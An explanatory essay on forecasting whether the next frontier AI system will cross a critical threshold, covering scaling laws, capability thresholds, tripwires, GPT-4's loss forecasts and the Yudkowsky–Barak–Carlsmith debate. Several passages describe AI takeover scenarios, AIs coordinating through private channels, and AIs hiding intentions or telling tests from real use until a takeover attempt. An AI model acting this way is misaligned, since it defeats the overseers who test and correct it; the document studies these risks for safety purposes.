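# Knowing in advance that the next AI system crosses the critical threshold

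## What it would take to know in advance

The critical threshold is the level of AI capability beyond which people could no longer correct a serious failure or recover from it. AI systems below that level can do harm, such as giving dangerous medical advice or helping a criminal break into a network, but the developer can withdraw the system, governments can respond, and engineers can build the next one differently. After a failure above the threshold, there might be nobody able to do any of this. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier models, therefore need to know whether they can tell, before they train or release the next system, that it will be the first to cross the threshold.

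Loss of control is the clearest example of such a failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by an international panel of experts, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The panel judged in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

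Engineers in most fields learn a great deal from failure. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the rest of the fleet. This method works only if people survive the failure and can act on what they learn. If developers knew which AI system would be the first whose failure they could not survive, they could keep learning by trial and error until then and save their most expensive precautions for that system. Without that knowledge, they must either take those precautions with every new system or accept that a release that looks routine may be the dangerous one.

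### How developers build a frontier model

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. Developers feed the model a huge amount of text, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

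Training compute and pretraining loss describe the stage. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written in FLOP. A developer can estimate it before starting. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and are busy 40% of the time, perform about 10^26 operations in sixty days. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39.

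Loss matters to forecasters because so much of what a finished model can do seems to come from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many later techniques mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, is more guarded. He agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on the training that follows.

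That later training, called post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs, such as code that runs correctly, and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add scaffolding, the tools, prompts and programs that let a model browse the web, keep notes and carry out a plan. Staff may use the system before customers do. After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model and attach new tools without repeating the pretraining, so a model can be more capable a year later than it was on the first day.

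### Five moments at which a developer could find out

Before training, developers can assess only the plan for a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes how they screen planned runs. Some set a compute level, measured in FLOP, below which a model skips detailed assessment unless it has a worrying speciality such as biological sequence data. For larger runs, research and assessment teams consider whether a new architecture or a more efficient algorithm is likely to bring a jump in capability. Cancelling a run at this stage wastes very little, but it is also when developers have the least evidence for doing so.

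During training, developers can examine unfinished copies of the model. They can track its perplexity on scientific text, or its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. A sharp departure can prompt closer testing and tighter security for the rest of the run. But the finished model will differ from these copies, and the Frontier Model Forum describes extrapolating from early snapshots as challenging.

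The third opportunity comes before internal use, and is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. Many forms of misuse need wide access to a model, so developers can address them close to release. The Frontier Model Forum names several dangers that can arise earlier: a model that takes unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, a model that deceives its testers, and a thief who copies the weights. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for capabilities it rates "High", but requires them during development for those it rates "Critical", whatever its plans for release.

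Company policies rely most heavily on tests before release, when time is short. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether it removes a particular obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating an entire attack, with human volunteers where necessary, costs so much that developers may not be able to do it for every model. Commitments on timing can also be loose. One developer wrote that it typically repeats its evaluations "as a frontier AI nears or completes training". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of such policies, scored that developer at 0% on evaluation frequency because it had set no interval in either computing power or time.

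The last source of evidence is use after release, when many people try things that no tester thought of. If harm builds up gradually, a developer that can quickly change or withdraw the system learns a lot this way at tolerable risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this approach does little against sudden, severe harm. A developer could discover that a system is beyond the critical threshold only when it causes a disaster.

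### Forecast, threshold and confirmation

A developer has to do three things to know in advance that the next system will cross the threshold, and being good at one does not make a developer good at the others.

Knowing in advance requires a forecast of how capable the system will be. Loss is the most regular quantity available for this, but even loss does not always follow its past trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected weaker models than those that arrived. The forecast must also translate loss into performance on the downstream tasks people care about, such as writing working software. Bengio and colleagues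 note that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

Knowing in advance also requires knowing where the critical threshold lies. Even a perfect forecast of the next model's benchmark scores would not settle this, because no benchmark shows the score at which recovery stops being possible. Companies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels written into a policy or a law that trigger added safeguards, usually well below the critical threshold. METR found them in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, sets its levels by identifying the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. This is sensible but covers only the routes that somebody has foreseen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety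 and Security* (2025) treats such thresholds as feasible to set for current and near-future models, but concedes that it is hard to anticipate the right precautions for capabilities far beyond them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to decide when a capability has become concerning enough to need more safeguards.

Finally, the developer has to confirm whether the finished system crosses the threshold. That depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, scaffolding or extra training. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a low score harder to trust. Passing a test can show that a model has a capability, but failing one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

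Suppose, as a made-up example of how the errors combine, that the critical threshold is 100 on some scale of capability, and that a developer leaves a safety buffer of 20 points by stopping at any measured score of 80 or more. Its next system has a true capability of 104, but the testers elicit 25 points less than that, so it scores 79 and the developer goes ahead. The buffer was too small for the shortfall in elicitation. It would also have been too small if the developer had tested well but set the threshold 25 points too high. If a system can do damage before anyone tests it, during training or in its first days of internal use, the buffer also has to be larger than the jump in capability from one system to the next, because a developer could go from a safe 79 to a true 104 in a single training run.

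Some proposals build in such margins. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led project, recommends a significant gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) would have companies watch for "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can have a dangerous one, and treat them as the last thresholds before the critical one. Both ideas give developers more time to respond if capability grows through the intermediate levels, but they still require a rough idea of where the dangerous level is.

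### Misses and false alarms

With this much uncertainty, any line will produce two kinds of error. In a miss, a system crosses the critical threshold while its developer believes it has not. In a false alarm, the developer halts or restricts a system that has not crossed it. Widening the buffer makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. In the example above, a developer with perfect tests would have unnecessarily held back a system with a true capability of 85.

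False alarms have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that countries face a similar choice. Delays also make patients and scientists wait longer for any benefits of the system. Rules adopted too early can entrench measures that do not work, and each needless halt makes the next warning easier to ignore. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses when outside auditors should examine a company, acknowledges that different parties may reasonably tolerate different amounts of false alarms and missed dangers.

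Still, a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. If a false alarm does harm C, a miss does harm L, and the next system has probability p of crossing the threshold, then halting is the better choice whenever p is greater than C/(C + L), provided that a halt would prevent the harm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should halt at a probability of about one in a thousand. A different ratio would change that figure, and so would doubt that one company's halt prevents anything while its rivals carry on. But with any ratio like this one, a developer who halts at the cut-off will nearly always have halted unnecessarily, even if every probability was exactly right, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the alarm is broken.

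### What makes a warning useful

How early a warning must come depends on the response it is meant to allow. Closer testing takes days or weeks, while major legislation, as Bengio and colleagues observe, typically takes years. A warning that gives a laboratory time to stop a training run may come too late for a parliament to pass a law.

A forecast also needs a stated probability. "This model could be dangerous" is compatible with every outcome and doesn't help a developer decide whether the risk justifies a delay. A developer can act on a forecast of 20%, and can check it alongside other 20% forecasts, about one in five of which should come true. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't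 happen and 0.64 if it does.

Knowing in advance that a system will cross the threshold requires a record of past cases, including those where the ability never appeared. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of small language models, sets out a minimum standard for early-warning claims, including a measured lead time, criteria fixed before the result is known, and a count of false alarms in runs where the ability never appeared. Its warnings came about 15% of a training run before the ability emerged, which would be roughly two weeks in a three-month run. The study does not establish that the method works on frontier models.

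No such record can exist for the critical threshold before it is crossed, because the first crossing happens only once and may be an event nobody recovers from. Forecasters can build a record only on lesser events, such as a benchmark score, the date a model reaches some capability threshold, or the size of the jump from one model to the next. We can only guess whether skill at these carries over to the critical threshold, though a poor record on them would be a bad sign. The useful questions about any actual case are therefore what somebody predicted, with what probability and on what evidence, what happened, and at which of the five moments the developer learned the truth.

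## A critical threshold whose location is unknown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody will know in advance which AI system will be the first to cross the critical threshold. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is best known for predicting that a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task) would kill everyone. A reader who finds that prediction far too confident could still accept the claim about advance knowledge.

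### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After, separated by the critical threshold. In the Before period, no AI system or group of systems could kill everyone or resist correction, so researchers survive any test that goes badly. In the After period, some system could do these things if it preferred to. Researchers need methods that work in the After period, but they can run survivable tests only in the Before period.

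Engineers often test under conditions that differ from real use, and this is usually good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is harder to test this way because the system can perceive the difference. They compare it to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would be a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do in command of an army.

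Researchers could try to make a test look like a real opportunity by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to seize power, then training it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dim enough to fall for this is not the AI that matters, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and the first true test of the theory would come only once an AI had a real opportunity to seize power. Newtonian mechanics accurately predicted almost everything people could then measure, yet it fails near the speed of light. The only advance signs were small anomalies, such as a slight error in its predictions of Mercury's orbit.

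In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, the book compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, from 10 billion dollars up to 1.25 trillion. Whoever reaches the top rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Because every safe rung pays, the climbers have a reason to try the next one.

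In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think nobody can tell in advance where the threshold is. A gradual change can have a sudden effect. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to slightly less than one more neutron, the chain reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction runs away. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger, yet only humans went to the Moon. AI might need only a similar increase in size, or a single missing piece such as good long-term memory, or it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Since nobody knows which change made the difference in our ancestors, nobody can tell how far a current model is from an equivalent change.

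*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* also cites the record of forecasters. In 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

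All this is better evidence that people don't know where the threshold is than that the threshold is sharp. Uranium and brains show that some smooth processes have sudden effects, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose both examples because they are sudden, and AI progress may not behave like either. The uranium example is also partly hopeful, because a physicist can calculate the multiplication factor before adding more uranium, but nobody has a comparable quantity for AI. The argument includes no probability that any particular system will cross the threshold, so it is compatible with any number of safe releases.

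### Four kinds of first critical try

Yudkowsky had earlier used "first critical try" to mean the first use of a system beyond the boundary. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) argued that part of this idea is trivially true. Anyone who opens a bottle of water gets only one try at not being poisoned, but we don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time, as they did when they landed on the Moon after practising on similar problems at lower stakes. The alarm therefore depends on a further claim, that work on weaker AI systems cannot teach developers enough about stronger ones.

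Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which means roughly that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Once AIs have this advantage, people can no longer rely on AIs being unable to do this and depend instead on what AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

With a *unilateral* advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other AI. Some agent would have to be the first to have it, so in principle this form of advantage begins at a particular time. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that an attempt succeeds with some probability, and there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, with no single moment of crossing. He thinks people could prevent a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one AI, and that they should try.

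A set of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they could take over together and are able to coordinate. There would also be a first moment when this advantage exists, but it might not coincide with a new model, because a company could create it by giving existing agents a new way to communicate. Carlsmith considers this advantage harder to avoid, since the natural defence against a powerful AI is other powerful AIs. A company might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and the two might join forces. People could delay this by relying less on AI guards and denying AIs private channels, but he thinks that if development continues, some set of agents will probably gain the advantage.

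In the two *correlation* forms, many agents seek power and overwhelm people without any agreement among themselves. Carlsmith expects the *short-term* version to be the hardest of all to avoid, because cutting communication between the agents doesn't prevent it. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one agent rebelling could tempt many of them in the same week. The *long-term* version is easier to avoid, since people would have months to deal with one escaped agent before the next. Neither version has a clear date for the critical threshold. Whether people can still recover depends on how many agents misbehave, how close together in time they do so, and how quickly anyone responds.

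Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that "we won't necessarily know" when the first critical try is happening. He adds a point that matters for testing, which is that a developer who releases a model because it supposedly can't commit some catastrophic act is making a critical try on that supposition, even if the model has good intentions.

### Many releases instead of one

Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that gradual deployment may remove the problem by spreading the crossing over many systems. He points out that capabilities have so far grown continuously, if exponentially, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. In his version of the story, successive Bobs work as interns, junior staff and managers, and perhaps as mayor of a real town, long before anyone could make one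 a dictator. If they had bad intentions, they would have to hide them perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects increasingly large failures well before one that kills everybody. He doesn't believe that a safety technique would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, as happens in the book.

Barak says he does not expect success by default, and thinks people could have many chances and miss them all.

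Yudkowsky replied to Barak in the comments below the post. He wrote that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and failures that kill the observer, and that researchers would still have to generalise across it even if they approached it continuously. Another participant asked whether Barak was claiming that success on problems A, B and C shows how a method will do on problem D, where an AI has a real opportunity to take over. Barak replied that there is no separate problem D. In his view, researchers face a long series of problems, and at each stage they only have to generalise from the problems they have already met to the next one.

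In the discussion of *contra collier on iabied*, Clara Collier makes the related objection that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first artificial general intelligence is radically different from the systems before it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, saying their argument requires only that AIs keep improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass people.

The evidence on how capabilities have grown favours Barak. But his case depends on visible misbehaviour also growing steadily, which steady growth in capabilities does not guarantee. Even if he is right about both, a gradual crossing makes advance knowledge harder in one respect. If the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed were 5% with the first of ten releases and rose by five points with each later one, reaching 50%, no single release would stand out as the one to stop.

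### Why no benchmark score marks the threshold

A benchmark measures a model under fixed conditions, but whether people could recover from the model's failure also depends on which systems it can reach, how many copies are running, and how good everyone's defences are at the time.

Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems, which Carlsmith quotes, pairs abilities with access. One entry is an AI that is smart enough to manipulate people and has a two-way channel to them. Another is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. Without the channel, or with the computers secured, the same model may be on the safe side of the threshold. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists access to real-world systems as one of several advances AI would need before humanity could lose control of it. An AI might gain that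 access through its own skill, or its owners might grant it.

The threshold's location also depends on defences outside the AI system. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that tighter control over DNA synthesis could reduce the danger from a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. A wave of AI fraud might lead banks to improve their detection before the losses became severe.

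A model could therefore cross the threshold after its release without any change to its weights, for example if a company made a million more copies or a government connected it to critical infrastructure. It could also fall back below the threshold as defences improved. To know in advance where the threshold lies, a developer has to forecast the state of the world when the system is used, including what the developer's customers and competitors will decide.

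### What a better forecast is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose developers score models on a capability index, a single scale that merges many benchmarks, and treat the critical threshold as a point on it. They forecast that the next model will score 170, with a standard deviation of 4, and they believe the threshold is at 185, with a standard deviation of 12. The two beliefs are independent and normally distributed.

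The expected gap is 15 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 4² + 12², or about 12.6. The model crosses the threshold if the gap is zero or less. Zero is about 1.19 standard deviations below the expected gap, so the chance of crossing is about 12%.

If the developers had a perfect forecast confirming that the model will score exactly 170, the standard deviation of the gap would fall only to 12, and the chance of crossing to about 11%. If they instead learned that the threshold was exactly 185 and kept their imperfect forecast, the standard deviation would fall to 4 and the chance of crossing to about 0.01%. Uncertainty about the threshold accounts for 144 of the 160 units of variance, so nearly all the benefit of better information would come from locating the threshold.

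Learning the threshold's location would be very useful even if the news were bad. If the threshold turned out to be at 165, the chance of crossing it would be 89%, and the developers would know to stop. A perfect forecast of the model would rarely settle their decision. If the forecast were anywhere from 166 to 174, the chance of crossing would stay between about 6% and 18%, and the developers would face much the same decision as before.

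The example makes the problem easier by putting the threshold on the same scale as the model. No measurements support a figure like 12, and a realistic figure might be larger. Better measures of models, such as the pretraining loss that Pachocki wants to use for shared safety standards, would reduce the uncertainty about the model, which is the smaller of the two.

### Whether smaller steps help

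Developers who don't know where the threshold is could still advance in small steps. Suppose they have safely reached 170 and want to go on to 190. With the same belief about the threshold, and given that it is not below 170, there is about a 62% chance that it lies between 170 and 190. They could make one leap of 20 points or take ten steps of 2. If they learn from each safe step only that they have not crossed the threshold yet, the total risk is about 62% either way.

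The steps also become riskier even as successes accumulate. The step from 170 to 172 has a risk of about 4%, and the step from 180 to 182, after five successes, has a risk of nearly 10%, because the developers expected a threshold around 185 and are getting closer to it. Someone who started out fairly confident that the threshold was very far away, or did not exist, could reasonably find a run of successes more reassuring.

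Smaller steps do help if developers learn something from each one about where the threshold is. If near misses on the way up narrowed the uncertainty from 12 points to 3, still centred on 185, a developer willing to accept a 1% risk could go as far as 178. With the original uncertainty, the same developer would have to stop at 157.

Barak and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether this kind of information will appear. The growing failures that Barak expects would provide it. A participant in the same discussion described how it might fail to appear. Suppose an AI's estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the estimate reaches some level, say 23%. Its capability grows smoothly, but people see 22 quiet days and then an all-out attempt. Another participant imagined AIs that learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of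 capability and become able to take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study the AIs that hid their intentions badly, but their methods would have to work on AIs they had never caught.

Barak answers that there will be many copies of each model, and rival models from other companies, so some would misjudge their chances and get caught. That is plausible if the AIs act separately and take risks, but less so if they are patient and content to let a later model succeed. Small steps also allow time to strengthen defences, which can move the threshold further away, but only if the developers wait between steps and somebody uses the time.

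### Tripwires

Without knowing where the critical threshold is, companies use the capability thresholds in their policies as a practical substitute, sometimes adding a safety buffer. Karnofsky calls such early stopping points tripwire capabilities. They are part of what he calls if-then commitments, under which a developer must have protections Y if a model has capability X, and will delay the model if necessary.

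Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, looks for capabilities that could arrive fairly soon, would be difficult to protect against, and could plausibly lead to disaster. As a rough guide to scale, a capability should carry a more than trivial chance of causing 100 billion dollars in damage or a substantial chance of causing 10 billion. This is far below human extinction, so a tripwire placed there might leave a wide margin. He proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for a model that guides a novice and one for a model that strengthens a state's programme. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research.

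A tripwire works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. Karnofsky criticises wording such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from an OpenAI policy of the time, because it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The tests that companies were using in 2024 were also much easier than the dangerous act. A model that can't answer exam questions about pathogens is presumably unable to guide somebody through making a weapon, so failure is reassuring, but passing is little evidence that a model is either dangerous or safe.

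Karnofsky therefore suggests that each tripwire have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the tripwire about novices and biological weapons, volunteers without expertise might use the model's help to attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way to find out, and he thinks the developer should then act as if the capability is probably there.

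People can also see a warning and carry on. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. When people doubted the hull, the company pointed to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made several more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. A rule set in advance for when to stop diving would have helped only if somebody had known enough about carbon-fibre hulls to choose the right sensor reading as the limit.

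A model that reaches the tripwire for AI research may also speed up progress toward the critical threshold. Karnofsky estimates that such a model could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of top researchers, when the leading teams had a few hundred each. Developers who had expected a year between the tripwire and the threshold might then have much less. His definition of the tripwire also covers AI that by any means causes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress compared with 2022 to 2024. The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and colleagues measured in 2026 might qualify. To decide, somebody would have to establish how much of the speedup AI caused, and whether a faster fall in loss on one company's code amounts to faster progress in what models can do.

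## GPT-4: forecasting a model's scores before training it

OpenAI was using loss on its own code to make forecasts well before 2026. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final pretraining loss and its score on part of a programming test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes both forecasts, which were close.

A training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI's engineers needed small runs that could reliably predict the results of the large one. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the forecasts, writing that some idea of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment".

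### The two forecasts

To forecast the loss, OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using no more than about a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured how well each one predicted the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss. More compute can't remove it, because even a perfect predictor can't always know what a programmer will type next. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any partial results.

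The programming test was HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the average of the negative log pass rate over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. For an invented example, suppose a model trained with a thousandth of the final model's compute has an average of 3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5%. If k is 0.2, a thousandfold increase in compute divides the 3 by about four, and the typical pass rate rises to 47%. With a k of 0.17 it would be 40%, and with 0.23 it would be 54%, so a small error in k changes the forecast considerably when compute increases this much.

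The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot. Forecasts for the other groups were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

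OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected problems on which larger models do worse. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where the outcome went against the odds. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

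This was a success, but outsiders can learn only so much from it. OpenAI gave no figure for the size of its errors and attached no probabilities to its forecasts. It also withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, so nobody else could refit the curves. OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished rather than before it started, though it used only information from before the start. It published no forecast for the exams GPT-4 took, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs began, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

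### Why loss is easier to forecast than a score

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and it improves even when a model makes only partial progress. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.1% to the right answer to a question, and a larger model assigns it 5%. The loss on that answer falls from 6.9 to 3.0, but both models will nearly always get the question wrong, so a test score will hardly change.

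Forecasters often deal with this in two stages. They use small models to fit a curve from compute to loss, then fit another curve from loss to accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form of the second curve as

accuracy ≈ a·σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, L is the loss (often measured on the benchmark's own answers), and the other letters are fitted numbers. Those numbers apply to one model and one benchmark, and forecasters can't reuse them for others.

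An error in the first stage carries over into the second. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% (random guessing) to 100%, and b is −10. In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about nine percentage points. Near either end of the curve, the same error makes little difference.

Loss and score are linked more directly when a model has to write out its answer, because the probability of writing a whole correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses this to show that if the loss on every token of the answer falls toward zero by the same power law as the model grows, the pass rate is roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the size of the model. Taking logarithms gives a formula much like the one OpenAI used for HumanEval. The derivation assumes that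 one correct answer is far more likely than any other and that every token gets easier to predict at the same rate. Real programs may satisfy neither assumption, but the derivation still gives a reason to try a power law.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are surprisingly hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log of the probability the model gives the correct choice, out of everything it could write next. The scorer then discards everything except the listed choices, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the model right if the correct choice has the highest probability.

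On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the starting quantity's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the scorer counted only the listed choices, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong choices. A model that gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 will be right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong choices, but wrong if it all goes to one. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how the probability of the correct choice will change with compute can't predict the score without also knowing how the probability of each wrong choice will change on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions, and that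 replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, the Brier score, doesn't recover the lost information. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices tend to rise together, which might one day allow a forecast for every choice. But for any given probability on the correct choice, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

HumanEval has no listed wrong choices, and this may be part of the reason OpenAI's forecast worked.

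### How far the curves extend

GPT-4 used a thousand times as much compute as OpenAI's small models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried a similar formula on public models and could not reliably forecast that far. They used the Pythia family, which has eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), together with copies saved partway through training. They predicted how the model trained with the most compute would do on 128 grade-school maths problems, using only models trained with less. The forecasts were reliable only when at least one of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With smaller models alone, the fitted constants were unstable.

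The same researchers also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. This kept the constants stable over a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. The method also requires the probability that the large model will give to the reference solution, which nobody knows before training.

OpenAI had some advantages over anyone working with public models, including training methods it had designed to behave alike at small and large sizes. This matters a lot because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that engineers choose before a run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings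 at each size and kept the best, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 they had a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. A team that tunes its small models badly could therefore wrongly conclude that loss is unpredictable.

Even with good tuning, the curve can't be extended reliably forever. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs at each size, and found that the curves agreed near the data but separated farther out. They separated because small models' losses are too far above the irreducible loss to constrain its estimate much.

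An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a second model, with 100 times the compute, has a loss of 2.2. Curves with irreducible losses of 1.0 and 1.6 can both fit these points exactly. For a model with 10,000 times the compute of the second, the first curve predicts a loss of 1.43 and the other predicts 1.71. Training a third small model with ten times the compute of the first would hardly help to tell the curves apart, because they differ there by only 0.03.

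### Which tasks follow a trend at all

HumanEval is only one test, and OpenAI chose it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study of public models. As pretraining loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

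They also found that a trend can depend on seemingly minor details. Two groups had trained models on several of the same collections of text and tested them on ten of the same tasks, but the trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, where the groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. On BoolQ, one group had no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss can also matter. On one task, models trained on one collection appeared to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

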